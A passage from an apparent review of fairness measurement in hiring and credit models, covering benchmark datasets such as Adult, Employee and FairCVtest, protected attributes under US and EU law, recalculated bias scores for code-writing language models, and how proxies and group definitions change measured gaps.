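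Suppose everyone in a town who wants a job has one. If 75 of 100 men and 60 of 100 women work, and the rest care for children or have retired, a model that predicts employment perfectly will have a demographic parity difference of 15 points, even though no employer has refused anyone. Age gaps are even harder to interpret. A model that predicts that most 80-year-olds are not working is correct, but its predictions don't show how employers treat older applicants.

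The inputs don't resemble a job application either. The 17 attributes include marital status, disability, citizenship, ancestry and whether a person's parents work. Education is the closest to a job qualification, and there are no columns for occupation, skills or years of experience. Ding and colleagues present their tasks as a way to compare fairness methods, which they distinguish from studying inequality in employment or pay. They also acknowledge that the data cover only the United States. Results vary considerably from state to state.

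### The Employee dataset

Some researchers use personnel records to match employment decisions more closely. One example is *Employee Dataset*, from the data-sharing site Kaggle. According to a copy of its description, Baselight's *Employee Dataset*, the data covers the staff of one company and has nine columns: education, joining year, city, payment tier, age, gender, experience in the current field, whether the person was ever "benched" (left without assigned work), and "Leave or Not", which is the label.

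The description includes thanks to "our HR department" but does not name the company or explain how the records were collected. Users therefore cannot tell which labour market the table represents or whether the company left some employees out.

The label is ambiguous as well. "Leave or Not" most naturally means that the employee left the company, which fits the research on employee retention proposed in the description. But the description also lists "leave-taking behavior" as a topic, which suggests holidays or sick leave. Even if the label means leaving the company, it doesn't distinguish employees who resigned for a better job from those the company dismissed. It also doesn't measure how well anyone worked, so a model trained on it predicts neither job performance nor suitability for a post.

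The label may also reflect past discrimination, a problem Kusner and colleagues raised about recorded outcomes in general. If a company rarely promotes women and more of them leave as a result, a hiring program that favours people likely to stay would rate women as worse candidates.

Huang and colleagues paired this table with what they call employability tasks, such as deciding whether to employ someone. These tasks make up 134 of the 334 prompts in their test of language models that write programs. Their counterfactual test does not use the table's rows or label, so the table's unknown origin does not affect their scores, but the choice of columns could affect them.

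They classify education, age, gender and city as sensitive. Four of the other five columns (joining year, payment tier, benching and departure) describe a person's history with a company that has already hired them, and the table was designed to predict the last of these, "Leave or Not". Years of experience is therefore the only neutral attribute that can be used for an outside applicant. Many employers would also consider education, but a program that did so would count as biased.

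The paper is inconsistent about which columns the models received. Its list of datasets pairs employability with the Employee table, but the example prompt for these tasks lists Adult's attributes. One of them is "final weight (fnlwgt)", the 1994 survey weight, so a program could judge a candidate's employability on a statistical correction.

*IBM HR Analytics Employee Attrition & Performance*, by Ajmal and Deshpande, describes another common personnel table as fictional data from IBM. Any gap between groups in it was created by whoever invented the records. The table could serve as a test with a known answer only if its makers had documented what biases, if any, they put in.

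### Candidates with a planted bias

The makers of FairCVtest did document the bias they put in. Peña and colleagues created 24,000 fictitious job candidates, building on *Bias in Multimodal AI* (2020), an earlier version without biographies. Each profile combines a real photograph with a real biography and name from someone of the same gender. It also has seven invented qualifications: education, availability, experience, a recommendation letter and proficiency in three languages. A formula then gives each candidate a fair score:

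$$T = \beta + \sum_{i=1}^{7} \alpha_i x_i + \alpha_s S$$

Here $x_i$ are the qualifications and $S$ is the suitability of the candidate's professional sector for the job. The researchers set the weights $\alpha_i$ by hand after consulting a recruitment expert. $\beta$ is a small random variation, so two candidates with identical qualifications can get slightly different scores. The formula does not include gender or ethnicity.

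The researchers then made a second set of scores that penalised women, to imitate a biased recruiter, and a third that penalised one ethnic group and favoured another. Because the fair scores remain available, a tester knows what each candidate would have received without the bias. Testers cannot make this comparison with Adult, since nobody knows what its respondents would have earned in a labour market without discrimination.

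In the main experiment, a neural network learned to score candidates from their photograph, biography and qualifications, without a column for gender. It then ranked 4,800 new candidates, about half of them women, and the researchers looked at the top 1,000. They also tested how accurately a separate classifier could predict gender from the network's internal features, compared with the 50% accuracy expected by chance.

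| Scores used in training | Women in the top 1,000 | Men in the top 1,000 | Demographic parity difference | Gender guessed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | 481 | 519 | 1.6 points | 65% |
| With a penalty for women | 271 | 729 | 19.1 points | 90% |
| With the penalty, gender signals removed from inputs | 472 | 528 | 2.3 points | 54% |

The network trained on penalised scores placed 210 fewer women in the top 1,000 than the one trained on fair scores. It satisfied fairness through unawareness, since gender was not an explicit input, but it inferred gender from the photographs and biographies and learned to apply the penalty. In the third version, the researchers removed words that reveal gender from the biographies and used SensitiveNets to suppress gender in the features extracted from the photographs. The network then could not identify which candidates had been penalised, and its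 ranking came close to the fair one even though it was trained on penalised scores.

The correction was less complete for ethnicity. With biased scores, the favoured group made up 50.8% of the top 1,000 and the penalised group 18.8%. After the researchers suppressed ethnicity in the photographs, the shares were 36.7% and 30.6%. The penalised group's selection rate was then 83% of the favoured group's, which passes the US "four-fifths rule", under which a ratio below 80% suggests discrimination. *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (2023), a survey of the field, notes that this rule of thumb strongly influences hiring research and is often criticised.

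A classifier could still guess a candidate's ethnicity correctly about 49% of the time, against 33% by chance. Peña and colleagues attribute this to information about ethnicity that remained in the qualifications. This is a problem for a dataset whose fair scores should have the same distribution in every group. Even the network trained on fair scores selected somewhat fewer candidates from the penalised group, which made up 30.8% of its top 1,000. A small gap on FairCVtest may therefore come from how the profiles were built rather than from the planted penalty.

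The fair score is also correct only by definition, because the researchers chose the formula. They say their suitability values for different professions serve purely academic purposes. Real candidates might differ in experience because of earlier discrimination or time spent caring for children, and the formula would count that difference as merit. FairCVtest can show whether a method removes a known penalty, but not how common or how large such penalties are among real employers. *Addressing Bias in LLMs* (2025) applies the same profiles to language models used in recruitment and again treats the fair scores as correct.

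Saldivar and colleagues aimed for realism instead. Between June 2023 and May 2024, they collected 1,211 anonymous CVs from volunteers in Europe, who also reported attributes such as age, gender, religion, origin and disability. They modeled 1,730 synthetic CVs on these, which protects the volunteers' privacy. The volunteers matched the European workforce fairly well in age and gender, but most were Spanish, and office and technical professions were overrepresented.

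The synthetic CVs contain education, work experience and skills, without names or photographs. A researcher can use them to check whether a hiring tool ranks women or disabled people lower, but not whether it overlooks the best candidates in those groups, because the CVs have no score for candidate quality.

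## Which attributes count as sensitive and how they are recorded

Lawmakers decide which characteristics a lender or employer must not hold against an applicant. Whoever compiles a dataset decides which of those characteristics to record, and in what categories. The researcher who runs a fairness test then decides which recorded columns to call sensitive, so the three lists often differ.

### What US and EU law protect

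The main US statute on lending is the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974. According to *Awareness in Practice* (Bogen, Rieke and Ahmed, 2020), it initially covered only sex and marital status, at a time when lenders required unmarried women to find a male cosigner. Congress later added race, colour, religion, national origin, age and income from public assistance. The Act does not name disability, but the federal Fair Housing Act forbids disability discrimination in home loans.

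Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits employment discrimination based on race, colour, religion, sex and national origin. The Supreme Court held in 2020 that firing someone for being gay or transgender is sex discrimination. The Age Discrimination in Employment Act of 1967 protects workers aged 40 or over, and other statutes protect disabled workers.

EU employment directives cover racial or ethnic origin, sex, religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation. The directives on goods and services, which include loans, cover only racial or ethnic origin and sex. For consumer loans, the 2023 Consumer Credit Directive also covers the grounds listed in Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, including religion, disability and age, though lenders may still offer different conditions if objective criteria justify them.

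| Characteristic named in the law | US credit | US employment | EU credit | EU employment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race or ethnic origin | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sex | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Religion | Yes | Yes | Consumer loans | Yes |
| Age | Yes, with exceptions | From 40 | Consumer loans | Yes, with exceptions |
| Disability | Home loans | Yes | Consumer loans | Yes |
| Marital status | Yes | No | No | No |
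| Income from public assistance | Yes | No | No | No |
| Education or occupation | No | No | No | No |

The table covers only federal and EU-wide law, and individual states and countries protect further characteristics.

A program can use age lawfully and still fail a fairness test. US regulations let a statistically sound credit scoring system use age as a predictor, provided it does not count against applicants aged 62 or over. In hiring, a US employer who prefers a 30-year-old to a 20-year-old does not break the federal age law, because both are under 40. The counterfactual test of Huang and colleagues compares the results for such pairs of ages and counts any difference as bias.

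### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, adds duties for companies that build or use certain AI systems. Its list of high-risk uses, *Annex III* (unofficial copy at artificialintelligenceact.eu), includes systems that filter job applications, evaluate candidates or make decisions on promotion and dismissal. It also includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness, except those used to detect financial fraud. The creditworthiness entry would cover a loan scoring model, but probably not a fraud detection model of the kind the Bank Account Fraud tables are meant for.

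Providers of high-risk systems will have to examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps to correct them. The Act refers to discrimination that EU law already prohibits and has no list of protected characteristics for this purpose, so the directives above still determine which characteristics are protected.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same date. Most systems on the market by then will be covered only if their design later changes significantly.

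The Omnibus also expanded who may use sensitive data to find bias. Previously, the Act allowed this only for providers of high-risk systems. Since July 2026, a new Article 4a has also allowed it for organisations that use such systems, and for providers and users of other AI systems. The processing must be strictly necessary. The National Law Review reported that Europe's data protection authorities had asked legislators to keep this limit.

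The permission covers what EU data protection law calls special categories of personal data. The list in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a* includes racial or ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, but not sex or age. A European bank therefore needs no exemption under Article 4a to compare approval rates for men and women, although ordinary data protection rules still apply. To compare ethnic groups, it must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be good enough.

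The bank must also not share the data with other parties, and must delete them once it has corrected the bias. So Article 4a can help companies audit themselves, but it does not provide a way to publish a dataset of real European borrowers that includes their ethnicity.

### What companies may record

US law requires some companies to record sensitive attributes and forbids others to do so. As Bogen and colleagues describe, mortgage lenders must report applicants' race, ethnicity and sex, while the rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act largely prohibit lenders from collecting such data for other consumer loans, except to test themselves for discrimination. Regulators feared that a lender who knew an applicant's race would be more likely to discriminate. The Federal Reserve twice considered relaxing the ban in the 1990s and decided against it in 2003, although supporters of a change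 had pointed out that the predicted harm had not occurred in mortgage lending.

This partly explains why few credit datasets have a column for race. It also makes discrimination harder to remedy. In 2013, regulators found that the car lender Ally Financial had overcharged more than 230,000 minority borrowers. Because nobody had recorded the borrowers' race, the regulators estimated it from surnames and addresses to decide whom to compensate, and some white borrowers received cheques by mistake.

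Employers face fewer restrictions on collecting sensitive attributes. When Bogen and colleagues wrote, private US employers with at least 100 workers had to report their staff's race and sex to the government each year. They could use data on applicants to check the outcome of a selection procedure, but not to select people.

Even a column with no missing values may mix self-reports with other people's guesses. Employers must let workers identify themselves, but may classify those who decline by looking at them. Mortgage lenders may likewise guess from an applicant's appearance or surname. A guess can be wrong about how someone identifies but still match what a prejudiced manager saw, which is arguably more relevant to discrimination. Researchers can't separate the self-reports from the guesses unless the dataset marks them.

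### Where benchmarks draw the line

Huang and colleagues treat six attributes as sensitive: age, gender, race, region, education and occupation. Bui and colleagues treat age, sex, race, city and region as sensitive, but education and occupation as neutral. Their appendix defines sensitive attributes as demographic characteristics related to legally protected status. Education fits that definition poorly, since no law in the table above names it, but city and region also fit it poorly. US insurers may lawfully consider a customer's area and age when setting premiums for individual health insurance, one of the tasks in both benchmarks.

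Researchers may treat an attribute as sensitive even if the law does not protect it. A person's city or schooling may reflect their ethnic background or their parents' income, and a researcher may consider it unfair to penalise them for either. However, education is a reasonable ground for a hiring decision when the job requires a degree.

Benchmarks can also leave out characteristics that the law protects. Marital status is one of the Adult attributes that Huang and colleagues offered to language models, but it is not among the six they test for bias. A program that rated married people higher would pass their test, even though US law forbids lenders from doing this.

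In *Privacy Disclosure Control Benchmark (PDC-Bench)*, Fujita, Nishiyama and Sakuma (2026) test whether language models mention a person's age or ethnicity when giving advice that does not require it. They organise this part of the benchmark by type of decision (hiring, credit, housing, education and insurance). They note that the attributes protected by US law differ between these areas and do not present a disclosure as proof of a legal violation.

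The choice of which attributes count as sensitive also affects how well a remedy appears to work. When Huang and colleagues asked GPT-4 to reason step by step and avoid attributes that might cause bias, the share of programs that depended on gender fell from 38.6% to 0.6%, but the share that depended on education fell only from 30.5% to 18.0%. Under the definition used by Bui and colleagues, the remaining uses of education would not count as bias.

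### Scores for attributes that some prompts never listed

A Code Bias Score also depends on how many prompts make an attribute available to the model. Huang and colleagues used all 334 prompts as the denominator for every score, although their three source tables have different columns. Race and occupation appear only in the table for the 93 income prompts. Education appears in the tables for the income and employment prompts (227 in total), and region appears in those for the employment and insurance prompts (241 in total).

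Dividing GPT-4's results by the number of prompts whose table includes the attribute gives a different picture.

| Attribute | Biased programs | Prompts with the attribute | Published score | Recalculated score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 102 | 227 | 30.5% | 44.9% |
| Age | 132 | 334 | 39.5% | 39.5% |
| Gender | 130 | 334 | 38.9% | 38.9% |
| Region | 84 | 241 | 25.1% | 34.9% |
| Occupation | 19 | 93 | 5.7% | 20.4% |
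| Race | 10 | 93 | 3.0% | 10.8% |

Education moves from third place to first. Race remains last, but its score more than triples. Huang and colleagues concluded that bias by occupation and race was relatively rare, but it appears rare partly because they counted prompts in which, according to their tables, neither attribute was available.

The recalculation assumes that programs used only the attributes in the matching table. The published counts are consistent with this assumption, since the number of biased programs does not exceed the number of prompts that should have listed the attribute for any of the five models tested. This holds even when a prompt counts if any of five runs produced a biased program.

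At least some employment prompts most likely included the city column from the Employee table, although the paper's sample employment prompt uses the Adult attributes, which include race but not region. If every employment prompt had followed that sample, only the 107 insurance prompts would have included region. But GPT-4 wrote a program that depended on region at least once in five runs for 145 prompts, and GPT-4-turbo did so for 173.

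Another possibility is that the models sometimes added inputs of their own. The paper's example of an employability program takes years of experience as an input, which the Employee table lists but the sample prompt does not. The figure for education is the same whichever version the employment prompts followed, since both include it. But the figure for race would be 10 out of 227, or 4.4%, if the employment prompts also listed race.

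The new ranking also needs caution because it compares education on 227 prompts with age on 334, which include insurance prompts that did not offer education. If none of the 132 programs that depended on age came from the insurance prompts, age would score 58% on the prompts that offered both attributes, well above education. If every insurance program depended on age, age would score only 11% on those same prompts. Separate counts for each task would settle the order.

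### Attributes added by the researcher

Researchers can add a sensitive attribute to a dataset that lacks one, as Bui and colleagues did with race and sex in German Credit. They supplied only the column names, so they did not have to make up values such as a borrower's race.

Such a test can show whether a model selects race as a predictor when offered it, but not whether using race would have changed any loan decision, because the test includes only the attribute's name and no real values.

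Filling the column with random values would not solve this. If a researcher assigned each of the 1,000 German borrowers to one of two racial groups by coin toss, the groups' shares of bad loans would typically differ by 2 or 3 percentage points through chance alone. A predictor might pick up this difference, but it would reflect the coin tosses, not the treatment of any real group. The invented attribute would also be unrelated to income, savings or housing, so deleting the column would remove every trace of it, whereas in real data the other columns often still contain information about the deleted attribute.

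A researcher could instead make the values depend on other columns or on the label, as FairCVtest does with its planted penalties. The test would then have a known answer, but the researcher would have chosen the size of any gap.

Bui and colleagues argue that models will often encounter sensitive columns because rules such as the EU AI Act encourage companies to collect the data for audits. But Article 4a of the Act permits the use of special categories of personal data only exceptionally, with strict controls on access, and the part that covers most AI systems creates no obligation to look for bias. A company that followed it would keep ethnicity out of the data for its ordinary scoring model, so the inserted race column resembles a careless company's table more than a compliant one's. The test is still useful because careless companies most need a program that leaves race out.

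### How grouping changes the gap

Once a table has a sensitive column, the researcher must decide how finely to divide people into groups. Fujita and colleagues arrange race and ethnicity in a tree with seven broad heritages, 16 ethnic groups and 31 specific ethnicities, and age in three life phases, seven decades and 50 exact ages. A test that compares only the broad heritages will miss a program that treats one small ethnicity badly if the others in the same heritage do well.

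Adult divides race into five categories, given here in the table's own terms.

| Race in Adult | People | Income above $50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| White | 41,762 | 25.4% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 1,519 | 26.9% |
| Black | 4,685 | 12.1% |
| American Indian or Eskimo | 470 | 11.7% |
| Other | 406 | 12.3% |

Many studies reduce the five racial groups to two. If a researcher compares White people with everyone else, a perfect predictor has a demographic parity difference of 10.1 percentage points. Comparing only White and Black people raises the difference to 13.3 points and drops 2,395 people from the data. Keeping all five groups and subtracting the lowest rate from the highest gives 15.2 points, and White people no longer have the highest rate.

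Recording race as only White or non-White can also make a poor remedy look successful. To close the gap between the two groups, a program would have to predict a high income for about 718 more non-White people. If all of them came from the Asian category, the measured gap would be zero, but the rate for Asian people would rise to 74% while the rate for Black people stayed at 12.1%.

Researchers have a practical reason to merge or drop small groups. Only 50 people in the "Other" category earned more than $50,000, so a test set with 30% of the data would contain about 15 of them. One changed prediction would move the group's result on equal opportunity by almost 7 percentage points. But if researchers leave the group out, they can't learn how a method treats it. Simson and colleagues found that fairness researchers widely excluded minorities when preparing their data, and that such decisions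 affected the fairness measures and the comparisons between models.

Researchers must choose a cut-off to compare two **age** groups, and different cut-offs can lead to opposite conclusions. For example, the first program that Huang and colleagues discuss, written by GPT-4, favours job candidates between 30 and 50. A cut-off at 30 could therefore show a bias towards older candidates, while a cut-off at 50 could show a bias towards younger ones.

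| Age | Accepted |
|---|---|
| 18 to 25 | 50 |
| 26 to 39 | 80 |
| 40 to 59 | 80 |
| 60 and over | 50 |

With an age cut-off after 25, the program accepts 50% of younger and 70% of older applicants, so it appears to discriminate against the young. Moving the cut-off to 60 makes it appear to discriminate against the old, because it then accepts 70% of younger and 50% of older applicants. At 40, the threshold in US employment law, both rates are 65%.

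A counterfactual test can avoid cut-offs by trying many ages on the same profile, but it can miss bias if it tries too few. Huang and colleagues took their test values from the generated programs, and none of the ages was above 65, so they missed some programs with a separate rule for people over 65. A manual check of one model's programs showed that the automated test had found 141 of 153 cases of bias. With values added from the census tasks of Ding and colleagues, the test found all 153.

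**Combinations of attributes** can hide a gap even when the groups are well chosen. Suppose an employer's program judges 100 applicants in each of these four groups.

| | Men accepted | Women accepted | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| White applicants | 60 | 80 | 70% |
| Black applicants | 80 | 60 | 70% |
| Both races | 70% | 70% | 70% |

The demographic parity difference is zero for both sex and race, yet the selection rate for Black women is 20 percentage points lower than the rates for White women and Black men.

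A US court faced a version of this problem in 1976. In *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors*, five Black women argued that the company's layoffs by seniority perpetuated its earlier failure to hire Black women. The company had hired White women during that period, and the court did not allow the plaintiffs to combine race and sex into a single claim.

Checking every combination of attributes leaves few people in each group when the dataset is small. Two sexes, five races and three age bands make 30 groups, which in a table the size of German Credit would average 33 people each, before the researcher sets any aside for training. Researchers testing language models are less limited, because they can write as many profiles as they need for each combination. Even then, they must keep the results for each combination separate. In the example above, changing applicants from men to women raises the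 acceptance rate by 20 points for White applicants and lowers it by 20 for Black applicants, so the average effect of sex is zero.

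## How neutral attributes hide or reveal bias

A neutral attribute is often both a legitimate reason for treating two groups differently and a proxy that brings a sensitive attribute into the decision. Job tenure, the time an applicant has spent with their current employer, is a typical example. Lenders take long tenure as a sign of steady income, but a group that employers hire last and lay off first will have shorter tenure.

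A hypothetical bank approves 80% of applicants with long tenure and 40% of those with short tenure, regardless of group. Each group has 100 applicants.

| | Long tenure | Of these, approved | Short tenure | Of these, approved | Overall approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 70 | 56 | 30 | 12 | 68% |
| Group B | 30 | 24 | 70 | 28 | 52% |

Two datasets record the same decisions by a bank, but only one has a tenure column. A researcher using the dataset without it finds an unexplained gap of 16 percentage points, which disappears when a researcher using the other dataset compares applicants with the same tenure.

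The gap in approval rates is the product of two differences. The share of members with long tenure differs by 40 points between the groups, and long tenure raises the chance of approval by 40 points, so the gap is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. A neutral attribute that strongly affects the decision can therefore turn a small difference between groups into a noticeable gap. In the credit approval dataset, Giang Thi Thu and colleagues found that 79.55% of applicants with a bank account were approved, compared with 5.86% of those without one. If the share of women with an account were 10 points lower than the share of men, that alone would produce a gap of about 7 points.

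Suppose that local employers used to turn away members of group B, and that 70 of the 100 would otherwise have had long tenure, as in group A. Then 40 people have short tenure because of past discrimination. This lowered each person's chance of approval by 40 percentage points, which adds up to 16 loans, the entire gap. Controlling for tenure compares these people with members of group A who also have short tenure, so the gap disappears. The plaintiffs in *DeGraffenreid* made a similar argument about layoffs by seniority.

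Controlling for tenure is reasonable if a researcher only wants to know whether the bank applied one rule to everyone, but not if the researcher wants to know whether discrimination has reduced the number of loans group B receives. The table looks the same whether or not employers discriminated, so deciding whether to control for tenure requires outside knowledge.

### Gaps that a neutral attribute may explain

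One response is to divide the gap into a part that a neutral attribute explains and a part that it does not. *Handling Conditional Discrimination* (Žliobaitė, Kamiran and Calders, 2011) writes this as

$$D_{\text{all}} = D_{\text{expl}} + D_{\text{bad}}$$

$$D_{\text{expl}} = \sum_i \big[P(e_i \mid m) - P(e_i \mid f)\big]\, P^{*}(+ \mid e_i)$$

Here $e_i$ are the values of the explanatory attribute, $m$ and $f$ are men and women, and $P^{*}(+\mid e_i)$ is the acceptance rate that everyone with value $e_i$ should have had. The paper illustrates the method with an invented university with two programmes.

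| | Women applying | Women accepted | Men applying | Men accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 800 | 15% | 200 | 25% |
| Computer science | 200 | 35% | 800 | 45% |

Overall, the university accepts 19% of women and 41% of men, a gap of 22 points. The researchers average the men's and women's rates in each programme to find the rates that fair treatment would have produced, which are 20% for medicine and 40% for computer science. At those rates, 24% of women and 36% of men would get in. The choice of programme explains 12 of the 22 points, and the other 10 are "bad" discrimination.

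The split depends on those assumed fair rates. If the researchers had used each programme's actual overall rate, 17% for medicine and 43% for computer science, the bad part would have shrunk to 6.4 points. They reject this option because medicine's overall rate is low partly due to bias against its many female applicants. Using it would make discrimination against women look like a neutral fact about medicine.

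Their practical complaint is that methods for reducing bias usually try to close the whole gap. When they applied two such methods to Adult and treated marital status as an explanation, the result was a bias against men. Treating working hours or age as an explanation led to a smaller bias in the same direction. Women in Adult work 36.4 hours a week on average and men 42.4, so a program that predicts high incomes equally often for both must favour women over men who work the same hours. (The paper's average incomes of $10,900 for women and $30,400 for men appear to be the percentages of each above $50,000.)

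It is difficult to decide which attributes may serve as explanations. Adult's relationship column explains a large part of the income gap, but two of its values are "husband" and "wife", so it largely repeats the person's sex. Žliobaitė and colleagues consider working hours a reasonable explanation and leave the decision about the relationship column to lawyers. Kamiran and Žliobaitė (2013), in *Explainable and Non-explainable Discrimination in Classification*, also expect the law or experts in the field to choose, and suggest education as a possible explanation for unequal recruitment.

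The method also assumes that all the bad discrimination in the past data came from direct use of the sensitive attribute. If employers shortened group B's tenure, that assumption fails, but the formula still counts all 16 points as explained.

**Conditional demographic disparity** leaves the choice of explanation open. *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2020) proposes it as a minimum standard of statistical evidence in EU discrimination cases about automated systems. The measure compares a group's share of the rejected applicants, $D$, with its share of the accepted ones, $A$, and then repeats the comparison among people who have the same attributes $R$. A disparity exists where

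$$D_R > A_R$$

At the bank, group B makes up 60% of rejected applicants and 43% of accepted ones. This disparity disappears when applicants are separated by tenure. Group B makes up 30% of both rejected and accepted applicants among those with long tenure, and 70% of both among those with short tenure.

The proposal fits a legal system in which judges interpret equality in context. The bank's lawyers can argue for conditioning on tenure, and the claimant's lawyers can present evidence about the employers. But the measure doesn't help the judge choose between their arguments. Conditioning on many attributes at once also leaves few people in each comparison, so some disparities will appear or vanish by chance.

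Some causal methods require the same choice in a different form. An essay in Phenomenal World (2019) describes path-specific methods, which trace how race affects a decision through other attributes. These methods keep only the effects along paths that someone has judged fair. For the bank, someone must still decide whether the path from group to tenure to approval is fair.

### Controlling for too little or too much

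*Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2018) describes two opposite errors, omitted-variable bias and included-variable bias. The first arises when a test leaves out something relevant to the decision. If lenders consider payment history and the dataset lacks it, the test may show discrimination where there is none. The public US mortgage files have this problem because they omit credit scores.

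Included-variable bias, a term from the legal scholar Ian Ayres, arises when a test controls for something it should not. His example is *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1971. In 1955 the company began to require a high school diploma for promotion, which excluded many Black employees. The Court found that the diploma had little to do with job performance and ruled the requirement illegal, whatever the company's motive. A regression that controlled for diplomas would have made the racial gap look smaller because it would have hidden the effect of the requirement.

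A test can hide deliberate discrimination in the same way. Under redlining, lenders refused mortgages in neighbourhoods where minorities lived. Jung and colleagues point out that an analysis controlling for neighbourhood would show no evidence of racial discrimination.

Ayres suggested including possible proxies but capping how much of the gap they may explain. Jung and colleagues object that such caps are hard to set and defend. They propose a method called risk-adjusted regression, which lets each attribute count only as far as it predicts the outcome that the decision is meant to control:

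1. Estimate each person's risk from everything known about them, including sensitive attributes.
2. Compare decisions between groups among people with the same estimated risk.
3. Calculate how far an unrecorded factor could change the result.

They applied it to 2.2 million pedestrian stops by New York police between 2008 and 2011. Officers frisked 44% of the White people they stopped, 57% of the Black people and 58% of the Hispanic people. The purpose of a frisk is to find weapons, so the relevant risk is the chance that the person has one.

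| Comparison with White pedestrians | Odds of a frisk for Black and Hispanic pedestrians |
|---|---|
| No controls | About 1.7 times as high |
| Controlling for all recorded factors | About 1.2 times as high |
| Controlling for estimated risk only | About 2 times as high |

Controlling for everything in the records removed most of the gap because the records included reasons such as "furtive movements". Officers noted these more often for some races, but they hardly predicted whether someone had a weapon. Controlling for risk widened the gap because the White people police stopped had an estimated 2.7% chance of being armed, compared with 1.5% for Black people and 1.7% for Hispanic people.

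A simulation in the same paper shows why both adjusted figures can be correct. The researchers generated frisks from a rule that ignored race. A regression with all controls correctly found almost no racial gap, since the rule treated people with the same record alike. But among people with the same risk, the odds of a frisk were 1.6 times as high for Black people and 1.7 times as high for Hispanic people, because the rule relied on factors that poorly predicted whether someone had a weapon.

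In the bank example, the result of a risk-adjusted test depends on whether tenure predicts repayment. In the table, either tenure alone affects risk or every applicant has the same risk.

| Why group B has short tenure | Tenure predicts repayment | Gap with no controls | Gap at equal tenure | Gap at equal risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its members moved to the area recently | Yes | 16 points | 0 | 0 |
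| Employers discriminated | Yes | 16 points | 0 | 0 |
| Either reason | No | 16 points | 0 | 16 points |

The risk-adjusted test detects a tenure rule that serves no purpose, which the *Griggs* Court would also have rejected, but it does not detect inherited harm. If discrimination left people with insecure jobs, and insecure jobs lead to missed payments, the bank's rule is accurate and the test finds no bias.

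The method also needs a measurable outcome. Police record whether a frisk found a weapon, but banks see repayment only from the applicants they approve, and employers may not agree on what good performance is. Estimating risk for rejected applicants requires assuming that they resemble accepted applicants with the same records. In the New York data, the gap persisted even when the researchers allowed for a hidden factor that tripled both the odds of a frisk and the odds of finding a weapon. Few datasets in this field are detailed enough to make such a check convincing.

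An older test, proposed by the economist Gary Becker, uses no controls and compares how often approved borrowers in each group repay. If a bank is stricter with one group, the members it approves should repay more often, as the women did in the earlier example of the strict clerk. But Jung and colleagues show that the test can wrongly indicate bias. Suppose White applicants have either a 95% or a 50% chance of repaying, Black applicants have either a 99% or a 50% chance, and the bank approves everyone whose chance is above 90%. Approved Black borrowers then repay more often, although the bank used the same standard for both groups.

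### Why deleting the sensitive column leaves the gap

Like the hours rule, the bank in the tenure example already satisfies fairness through unawareness, so deleting the group column changes nothing.

Deleting the sensitive attribute can also fail when past decisions did use it. In a hypothetical case, human loan officers ignore tenure and approve 70% of group A and 50% of group B, a gap of 20 points. A developer deletes the group column and trains a model on their decisions. Because most applicants with long tenure belong to group A, the model predicts a 64% chance of approval for applicants with long tenure and 56% for the others. With a cut-off of 60%, it approves everyone with long tenure and rejects the rest. This approves 70% of group A and 30% of group B, doubling the gap to 40 points. Keeping the group column would have been worse, because the same cut-off would have approved all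 of group A and none of group B.

*Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning* (Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra, 2022) defines *induced discrimination* as a change in the causal influence of neutral attributes associated with the sensitive one. This example fits the definition because tenure had no influence on the loan officers' decisions but now determines the outcome of every application. Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra found that leading methods for fair learning can also cause induced discrimination, so the problem is not limited to simply deleting the sensitive attribute.

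Žliobaitė and colleagues used simulated admissions data for 10,000 men and 10,000 women to show how a neutral attribute can carry gender bias. In one version, decisions depended on test scores and gender but not on the programme. A decision tree trained without the gender column still reproduced the bias by using the programme as a proxy. The bias grew as the link between gender and programme became stronger, and disappeared when men and women chose programmes at equal rates. The researchers then deleted gender from real data. In the Adult dataset, a clear gap between men and women remained even after they allowed for explanatory attributes. They expected deletion to work reasonably well in a Dutch census table, where most columns had weaker links to gender.

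### How to measure the strength of a proxy

Researchers usually measure how much the remaining columns reveal about the sensitive attribute by training a second model to predict it from them. In the bank example, guessing "group A" for long tenure and "group B" for short tenure is right 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Several weak proxies can add up to a strong one. Suppose a table has more columns like tenure, each of which predicts group membership correctly for 70% of applicants and is unrelated to the others within each group. A majority vote among three of them identifies the group correctly for 78% of applicants, and a vote among eleven does so for 92%. A developer who checks one column at a time and removes only the strong proxies could therefore leave columns that together identify almost every applicant's group. Hobbies, school names and employment gaps might be weak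 proxies that combine in this way.

If the groups differ in size, balanced accuracy is the better measure, for the same reason it is in German Credit, which has unequal numbers of good and bad borrowers.

For single columns, Žliobaitė and colleagues use information gain, the reduction in uncertainty about $s$, the sensitive attribute, once the column $e$ is known:

$$G(s, e) = H(s) - H(s \mid e)$$

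$H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that equals 1 bit for two equally likely groups. Knowing an applicant's tenure lowers the uncertainty about their sex to 0.88 bits, a gain of 0.12. The same formula can measure how much a column reveals about the decision, and for tenure that gain is also 0.12 bits. Comparing the two gains helps in choosing which columns to remove. A column that reveals a person's sex but nothing about the outcome can be removed with little loss of accuracy. Tenure reveals equal amounts about both, so removing it lowers accuracy, while keeping it preserves the gap.

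A high score shows that a program could reconstruct the sensitive attribute, but the program might still ignore even the strongest proxy in the table. A researcher has to change or remove a proxy to see whether it affects decisions. Giang Thi Thu and colleagues mapped the links between columns in several credit datasets, using Bayesian networks. In the PAKDD data and in a table from a Central Asian lender, sex was connected to the credit label only through other attributes. The researchers treat any such connection as a sign of possible bias, but a map alone cannot show whether the attributes in between are fair grounds for a decision.

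### When deletion makes outcomes worse

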